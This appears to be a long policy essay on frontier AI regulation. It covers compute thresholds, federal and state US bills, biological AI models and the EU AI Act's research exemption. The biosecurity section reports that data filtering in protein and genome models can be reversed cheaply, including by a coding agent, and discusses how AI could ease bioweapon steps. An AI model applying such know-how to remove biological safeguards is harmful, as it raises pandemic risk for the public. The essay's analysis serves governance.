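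The states could fix the worst gap without changing any threshold by letting attorneys general fine every frontier developer that fails to report an incident. A report takes a few hours to write, so even a small company has no good excuse for not sending one.

### Proposals for a federal law

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a federal version on 2 June 2026. The discussion draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test for large developers, but wouldn't count a company with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. The start-up with $30 million would have no federal duties, not even the one-page report.

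The draft is stricter on large developers than any of the state laws. It would require them to hire an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first within a year of the act and then twice a year. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate, the auditor would have to tell the center within seven days. The center could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe. Ball had suggested a similar but voluntary system.

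Judging a framework is more useful than checking compliance with it, but much harder. Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. An auditor would have to estimate the chance that a model helps someone kill thousands of people and weigh it against benefits such as faster drug discovery. The lack of standard tests that Lofgren complained about in 2024 would be an even bigger problem here. Auditors might end up approving anything that resembles common industry practice.

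The draft also handles incidents better. A developer would have 15 days to report any theft of model weights, loss of control or failure of its safeguards, even if no one was hurt. The maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that did not publish its framework for a month could owe about $30 million.

In return, states would lose some of their power. Section 121 of the draft is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which suggests it would affect laws like SB 53 more than laws about how AI is used, such as Colorado's. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal act.

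Replacing the state laws would give companies one set of rules instead of what Levi and colleagues call a patchwork, and a large laboratory would probably face stricter duties. But the public would lose some protections, because New York and Illinois would have to wait 15 days for most incident reports instead of 72 hours, and developers with revenue of $50 million or less would no longer have even basic duties. The draft's transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Any limit on state laws should expire at the same time, or developers might be subject to neither state nor federal rules.

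California and New York can let developers follow federal rules on incident reports instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if the federal law required equivalent audits.

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July 2026. The New York act and most of the Illinois act will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a federal law displaces them first.

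## DeepSeek-V3 and capable models below the computing threshold

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained it with about a third of the computing power needed to place a model in the EU's upper tier, and a thirtieth of the amount that US states later chose for their frontier laws. Computing power may therefore be the wrong thing to measure, although some capable models would fall below the threshold under any measure, and the alternatives have problems of their own.

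### How to estimate training compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this standard approximation to compare open models. The word "active" matters because many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token.

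DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its training compute was about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in this calculation would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the computing threshold.

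The hardware provides a check on this figure. The main training run took 2.664 million hours of chip time, or about 9.6 billion seconds, so if the figure is right, each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second. That is a believable speed for the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used.

Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. Unlike a mixture of experts, it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is nearly four times the EU threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. In DeepSeek's tests, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama and the other open models of the time, although it was trained with less than a tenth of Llama's compute.

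DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, is even closer to the EU's threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives 33 trillion training tokens. The main training run therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold.

DeepSeek then made specialist versions of the model for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and improved them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists. If these later training stages added more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the official total, V4-Pro is above the EU threshold.

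Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute for making private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out the compute that trained a "parent" model which the final model learned to imitate. DeepSeek's specialists seem to be parents, so the company could probably leave out most of the reinforcement learning. It would have had to count that training if it had applied it directly to the final model.

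The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer could report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took almost 1.3 × 10^25. An error of this size matters little if the threshold only decides who gets a closer look, but more if a model just below it gets no scrutiny.

### Why compute can mislead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how developers train their models, combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score. The table compares some of these scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

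| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | None | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | None | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | None | 149.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | EU | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | EU | 150.0 |
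| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | EU and US states | 147.1 |

Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro and scored slightly lower, though the difference in scores is within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but only a very large error would change the comparison with V4-Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the EU threshold and V4-Pro is not, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet is clearly the weaker model.

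These comparisons slightly understate how well compute predicts capability, because the models come from different companies and different times. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other, and GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute and scored more than nine points higher. This fits Google's 2023 argument that more compute reliably produces a better model only when the methods stay the same. A legal threshold has to cover models from different companies over many years, so regulators can't assume that the methods will stay the same.

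The mismatch arises mainly because training methods improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model released alongside V4-Pro, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used more than that to train V3 sixteen months earlier, yet the basic version of Flash beat the basic version of DeepSeek-V3.2, an improved V3, on most of the company's benchmarks.

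Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model, can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows how much the total for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, depends on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Gemma's own training took 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the compute used to run the teacher and produce the answers Gemma learned from raises the total to 2.46 × 10^24. Adding the teacher's training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24, more than four times the original figure.

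DeepSeek also used distillation to give V3 some of the reasoning patterns of R1, another DeepSeek model. The company reports that this notably improved V3's reasoning, although the last stage of training, which included the distillation, took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip hours, or less than 0.2%.

The Commission could close this gap by also counting the compute used to train the teacher model. But the developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher, and the rule would also put many small, harmless models distilled from large ones in the upper tier. New York tried to cover distilled models in its original RAISE Act, as Maldonado notes, but dropped the provision in the March 2026 amendments.

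The state laws and the Commission's guidelines both count a model's own reinforcement learning toward its compute total, but a modest amount of it can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, as happened when DeepSeek built R1 on V3. Epoch AI estimates a total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1, only about a fifth more than V3's main training run. A regulator comparing the two totals would have little idea that R1 could work through much harder problems than V3.

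A model can also do better by spending more compute on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds don't count this compute. He suggests, using illustrative numbers, that an ability which would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that spends more compute on each answer. In a real example from DeepSeek, V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks with about a quarter of the training compute when given a larger reasoning budget, though it still does worse on the hardest agent tasks.

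Extra computation per answer costs money, which should discourage some misuse, though someone planning a cyberattack on a bank may need only one good answer. This protection also doesn't last long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

Whether the EU's threshold should have covered V4-Pro depends on what the upper tier is for. V4-Pro was some way behind the frontier when it came out. GPT-5.5 Pro, released a day earlier, scored 161.3, more than 11 points higher, and DeepSeek puts its own model three to six months behind on reasoning. If the upper tier is meant for the most advanced models at a given time, leaving V4-Pro out is defensible. If it is meant for any model above a fixed level of danger, a model about as capable as GPT-5 should be included, especially since anyone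 can download V4-Pro and remove its safeguards. The threshold failed more clearly with DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the leading models when it came out.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. It counts each main training run once, even if the developer releases several versions of the model.

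The 33 models came from only 12 developers, with eight from OpenAI and six from Google. A developer can reuse much of its safety process for each new model, and the AI Office can examine that process once, so the office's workload should grow more slowly than the number of models.

Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 probably exceed that threshold too. Epoch AI doesn't have figures for many of the strongest models released since, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

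Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast assumes that spending on the largest training run keeps roughly tripling each year. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms and spreads to more developers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

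Growth could be slower because companies need their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who thought a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Using that many for months would have left too few for customers and experiments. Developers have instead found ways to improve their models with less computing power, so the forecast should worry regulators less, but the threshold is also less useful to them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, even GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, falls below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

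### The EU's review of its threshold

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the 10^25 threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

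France had a particular interest in the outcome. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the Paris company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A modest increase in the threshold would have freed both from the presumption.

An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, so the Commission seems more likely to raise or lower the threshold than to replace computing power as the measure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still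 10^25 in September 2026, when Ansari surveyed the existing rules.

The obvious change would be to raise the threshold to 10^26, in line with the US states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a group of researchers led by Erben recommended this, together with regular reviews. The higher threshold would keep the upper tier small enough for the AI Office to supervise properly. But of the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it. GPT-5 would drop below it, and DeepSeek could use ten times as much compute as it did for V4-Pro before the presumption applied.

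Raising the threshold therefore avoids covering too many models but increases the number of capable models it misses. It would make sense only if the Commission were also prepared to designate capable models below the threshold, which requires staff and good tests.

### Capability tests, user numbers and research spending

Maldonado would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the definition with companies and update it regularly. Basing it on capabilities is appealing because they are much more closely related to the danger than computing power is. It would also treat equally capable models alike, regardless of how their developers trained them.

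California considered something similar in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May covered models above 10^26 FLOP and any that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later removed the second test and added the $100 million cost requirement. The original wording might have covered efficient models like V4-Pro, but it would have been hard to apply because developers had no known model above 10^26 FLOP to compare theirs with until Grok-3 came out in 2025.

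Even with a better reference point, benchmarks are imprecise. Epoch AI's score for V4-Pro has a margin of error from about 147 to 157, so if the law drew the line at 150, nobody could be sure which side the model was on. A general score is also weak evidence of a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and a test for that danger is harder to design. Developers run many of the tests themselves, and a developer that wanted to avoid the strict category would have a reason not to look for its model's best performance.

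Another option, proposed by researchers led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, is to count users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Providers would report each month how many people used a model directly, and the AI Office would decide when the number was large enough to put the model in the upper tier. Providers with only a few thousand users wouldn't have to report. Most companies already keep these figures, so reporting should cost them little.

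Counting users makes sense if the worry is shared defects, since even a mediocre model can do a lot of harm if millions of people rely on it. But the study acknowledges that this measure would bring more providers under the rules and require regulators to develop expertise in harms such as misinformation. Counting direct users also leaves out people affected by someone else's use of a model, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer ranks with a chatbot.

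User counts are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A model used only by a few dozen people inside the company might be the most dangerous one in existence. User counts are also available too late to trigger precautions during training and are unreliable for open models, as the California working group pointed out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion a year in AI spending is harder to escape through technical progress, but a capable developer could plausibly stay far below it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's full training at $5.6 million, assuming it rented chips for $2 an hour. That excludes earlier research and experiments, so the company's total spending was certainly higher. Outsiders would also have trouble checking how much of a large company's budget went to AI research rather than other work, such as running its search engine.

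### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is still that developers can estimate compute before training, unlike test results or user numbers, so they have time to protect the weights and plan their tests. Research spending is also known early, but it identifies companies rather than the particular models that need testing.

Compute is also harder to hide than most things about a model. Ansari's paper on hardware notes that large training runs need specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. In one set of experiments, software used data such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Those tests assumed cooperative users. A developer trying to avoid detection could disguise its work or split it among several providers.

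Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to verify developers' compute figures. Those figures are hard to dispute only once an inspector has the developer's records, and outside estimates can be badly wrong when a developer publishes nothing. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose true figures were known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

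Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reports that the researcher Sara Hooker considers the link between compute and risk unstable, while Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a practical tool but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari concludes, much as the California working group did, that compute is a useful first filter but not enough by itself.

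The EU's law fits that conclusion better than the state laws do, because the Commission can move a model below the threshold into the upper tier if it is capable enough. In California, New York and Illinois, officials can't apply the frontier duties to a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if tests show it is dangerous.

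## Biological AI models: narrow systems with dangerous capabilities

Some of the AI models that most worry biosecurity researchers are narrow systems that work with proteins or DNA. Their developers trained them with far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs, but a future model of this kind might help an expert make a disease deadlier. These models are the hardest case for a rule that puts strict duties on general-purpose models and light ones on narrow systems.

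### What biological models do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, so a computer can store it as a string of letters. DNA can be stored the same way, which lets biologists use the methods behind language models. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model, ESM3, by hiding parts of the sequence, structure and function of billions of proteins and having the model fill in the gaps. A scientist can specify part of a protein and have ESM3 propose the rest. The company used it to design a glowing protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known one.

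Evo 2 does something similar with DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from organisms of every kind. The model learned to predict the next letter, and researchers can use it to estimate the effect of a mutation or to write new sequences. Arc Institute, the research organisation behind Evo 2, announced in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that it was publishing the model's weights, code and training data.

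Both models are narrow by most definitions, because neither can write an email or fix a spreadsheet. Within biology, though, they can do many jobs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts them in the same "general-purpose" category as the leading language models. Toner and Fist used AlphaFold as their example of a narrow model. They thought an advanced version could pose serious risks, and left open how the law should handle it.

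The useful and dangerous abilities of biological AI models are often the same. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to study the coronavirus, and the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Health officials can use such a model to identify dangerous variants early, but an attacker might also use it to learn which variants are dangerous.

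CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* distinguishes the risk from biological models from the risk from chatbots. A chatbot could give more people the knowledge to attempt an attack, while a future biological model could help someone develop a more harmful pathogen than they otherwise could. If that is right, narrow models rather than chatbots would increase the severity of the worst possible attack.

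### Which rules reach them

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on their security measures and safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc Institute released Evo 2.

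The lower threshold was sensible, because biological models are much smaller than leading chatbots. EvolutionaryScale used just over 10^24 FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and by the usual formula its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models are above the order's biological threshold but far below its general one.

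But the order would probably have missed the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. It has only 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through ESM3's 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The order also required only reports, so a company could have told the government that its model was dangerous and then published it anyway.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover these models. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 used about 1% and 2% of the computing power at which those laws start to apply. A much larger successor might also be exempt, because the laws cover only foundation models designed for general output. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because specialised models might be just as dangerous, yet the law he signed a year later leaves them out. Proposals for stricter oversight can have the same gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,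 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent audits for general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best, and this would exclude ESM3 and Evo 2.

The EU's position is less clear. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that the AI Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The main obstacle is the language test in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. (Qureshi and colleagues think even the smallest ESM3 passes the guidelines' compute test, but they give it the largest version's figure.)

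Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests two ways around the obstacle. The Commission could decide that protein sequences count as language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use the guidelines' exception for models that fail the usual test but can do a wide range of distinct tasks.

The second suggestion is more convincing. The guidelines refer to text and speech, so the Commission almost certainly meant human language. Whether protein design, structure prediction and similar tasks count as a "wide range" is less clear, because the Act doesn't say whether a model can be general within a single field.

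The answer matters because the Commission can place a model in the upper tier only if it is general-purpose. Yet Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for such decisions, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the legislators apparently expected some biological models to qualify. Putting Evo 2 only in the lower tier would achieve little, because its developer would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which would make a dangerous model safer.

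Qureshi and colleagues think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3. They also want it to revise the guidelines. A more lasting solution would be to amend the Act so that a model could enter the upper tier because of its dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take years, but the Commission would no longer have to classify a protein model as general-purpose to place it in that tier.

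China has approached the problem according to what AI is used for. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a Chinese safety framework has five risk tiers and places AI for designing pathogens in the tiers called "major" or "especially major".

### What developers did voluntarily

With few binding rules, developers have mostly chosen their own precautions. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences from viruses and from agents listed as dangerous from the training data of its open model, and made the larger versions available only through an online service with safety filters. Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. The web server for AlphaFold 3 blocks predictions for certain viral proteins.

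*Protein Set Transformer*, by contrast, presents a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the model to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. They may well be right, but they made that decision on their own.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to safety testing, but developers tested fewer than 2.5% of the biological AI models they released, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black. Many of the untested models are probably harmless. Still, according to a count cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The count showed no sign that developers were more careful about access when a tool was easier to misuse.

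Leaving out training data weakens a model in the intended areas. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on most other tasks, and the gap grew with model size. This is encouraging for developers who want to publish a useful model without its most worrying abilities.

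The protection from filtering doesn't last once the weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training could restore the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in their largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might hold up better in much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from an earlier test of Evo 2. The test recovered some of the ability that filtering had removed, but a smaller tool built for the task still did considerably better. Filtering a large model is of limited use if a more specialised one is already available, and a rule covering only the largest biological models would have the same weakness.

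These studies measured how well models predict things about viruses, not whether those models could help someone cause an outbreak. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects protein models' predictive performance to that risk.

### How much risk comes from each kind of model

The evidence about general-purpose models is mixed. Chan and colleagues review a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to mid-2025 language models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although some made more progress. But in a 2026 study of computer-based biological tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. So far, AI seems to help much more with analysis than with practical laboratory work. However, the trial's models are now well over a year old, and current ones may do better.

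Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which a specialised AI model designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. In the closest result, researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. A virus that threatened people would also need several other traits, such as the ability to spread from person to person. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that such research is moving faster than its regulation.

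Sceptics such as Peppin et al. (2025) think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, because an attacker would still have to do everything else an attack requires. Qureshi and colleagues reply that an attack is a chain of steps, and that making several steps easier raises the chance of completing them all. If there are seven steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of success is about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance to 70% at four of the steps, the overall chance rises to 3%, nearly four times as high.

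The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle the argument, because four times a tiny chance is still tiny if one step remains almost impossible. Qureshi and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which steps ESM3 might ease and didn't measure the effect. They also acknowledge that their model simplifies the practical barriers. The main dispute is about how hard the laboratory work is, and better studies of the models alone can't resolve it.

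Biological tools and general-purpose AI may matter more in combination than either does alone. In 2024, GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considered novices unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because the tools required both scientific knowledge and programming skill. It expected general-purpose AI to overcome those barriers eventually by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results.

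AI agents can now operate biological models, and Claude has designed proteins on its own that worked when researchers tested them. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to undo Evo 2's data filtering in a weekend. They consider the misuse risk from the result low because better tools for the same tasks were already public. But safeguards that depend on attackers being poor programmers won't last long now that coding agents can do the programming.

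If a novice needs an agent to use a biological model, that partly restores the case for stricter duties on general-purpose models, because the agent's developer can test whether it gives such help and make it refuse. Righetti and colleagues want these developers to check whether their models could modify or build dangerous biological tools, as well as whether they reveal dangerous information. Such tests wouldn't stop a trained biologist, who can download a biological model and use it without an agent.

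### Thresholds, DNA orders and data

A capability threshold could apply to narrow and general-purpose models alike. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee et al. (2026) at the think tank RAND propose an "if-then" framework in which a biological tool that reaches a specified hazardous capability triggers a policy response prepared in advance. They argue that governments currently have no way to tie safeguards to particular advances. Chan and colleagues likewise want developers' responsibilities to grow with their models' capabilities.

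As with chatbots, such thresholds are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Black and colleagues want tests designed to rule out particular harms, since the usual probing can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Until such tests exist, officials could at least use a low compute threshold, like the one in Biden's order, to identify which large models to examine.

Because people can easily alter a published model, the timing of evaluation also matters. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for evaluating biological AI models before their capabilities become widely available, which for an open model means before release.

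Another approach is to screen DNA orders before a design becomes physical. Most people who want a piece of DNA order it from a company, which can check the sequence and the customer before making it. Screening works whether the design came from a narrow model, a chatbot or no AI at all, and a coding agent can't easily get round it. But many screening programs look for similarity to known threats, and AI can produce proteins that do the same job with a different sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs whose makers had recently updated them to catch such proteins. Two were already robust, and further upgrades improved the others. The programs will have to keep improving as the design tools do.

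Governments could also restrict data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost only $50,000 now, while the protein data it learned from cost about $12 billion to produce. If data is the scarce input, controlling it may work better than regulating models by the number of operations used to train them. Righetti and colleagues support a proposal for tiered access, under which researchers would need accreditation and approval to use the most worrying new datasets. Maiwald and colleagues' results give this idea some support, because their models needed data from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well and learned little from other families. Restrictions can't recall public data, so they would mainly help with unreleased datasets.

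### The burden on academic biology

The strongest objection to all these controls is that much of the burden would fall on scientists trying to cure diseases. Black and colleagues acknowledge that weakening a model's performance on viruses could slow vaccine design, where speed matters most in a pandemic. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries, so a general licensing scheme would create a lot of paperwork and add very little safety. Small academic teams could hardly meet the duties that the EU imposes on OpenAI. Three graduate students at MIT, for example, built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

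*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper in the journal Science, responds to this objection by proposing to evaluate only the riskiest classes of model, such as those trained on especially sensitive new data about pathogens. It warns that trying to control a wide range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. Regulators would have some freedom to change the classes, such as by adding AI that can run laboratory experiments by itself. This seems the right compromise. A team studying plant enzymes would have no new duties, while one training a model on data about how viruses spread would need an evaluation before publishing the model. A public institute could do the testing for small teams, so that safety didn't depend on their budgets.

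DNA screening is easier on academics than rules on models, because the companies that make the DNA do most of the screening. Rules on access to data are harder on academics, since a young researcher at a little-known university may struggle to get accredited.

Hopkins instead answers the objection by arguing that the EU's strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful biological models, and that the Act's research exemption leaves room for academic work. The exemption wouldn't cover ESM3's largest version, which EvolutionaryScale offers commercially. But universities and research institutes develop many biological models, and a virus model published by a university is just as easy to misuse as one sold by a company.

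## The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research

The EU AI Act's research exemption, which Hopkins relied on to answer the worry about academic biology, is several overlapping exemptions. Some depend on a model's purpose, and others on whether its developer has released it or started using it. Lawyers disagree most about models that a company develops and uses only in-house, which may be more capable than any model on sale.

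### What the provisions exempt

The exemptions depend on two legal terms. A company "places on the market" a model or system when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. It "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, whether by someone else or by the company itself.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed specifically for scientific research and put into service for that "sole purpose". A university couldn't rely on the exemption for a chatbot that a company built to sell, because the chatbot wasn't developed specifically for research. The university would also lose the exemption for its own research model if it started using the model to answer students' questions about enrolment. The article sets no limit on training compute, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can qualify.

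Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development for any purpose until the developer places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. A company can therefore train and test a hiring system without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as no employer is using it yet.

Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, that is, trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) says that the developer of a high-risk system must either meet special conditions for such a test, such as writing a testing plan, or run it in a regulatory sandbox (a trial programme that authorities supervise).

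Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before its developer places it on the market. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply only to general-purpose models, so the developer of a prototype doesn't have to meet them. This exclusion suits a commercial laboratory better than Article 2(6) does, because it doesn't require the research to be scientific or to be the model's only purpose.

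The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). Under the recital, the Act also still applies to any other AI system that researchers use.

Recital 109 exempts people who develop *or* use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, whereas Article 2(6) requires both the development and the use to serve research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) rejects the broader reading of the exemption because a recital can't override an article.

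### Whether the Act covers in-house models at all

AI companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies also use their models to help build the next generation. The EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use, but the EU AI Act has no equivalent wording.

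The simplest reading of the Act favours the companies. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. A developer that keeps a model to itself hasn't placed it on the market in the ordinary sense.

One reply is that "placing on the market" could include supplying a model to one's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, because their examples include a model used for internal processes. But Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words, and this reading would leave little difference between two terms that the Act treats separately.

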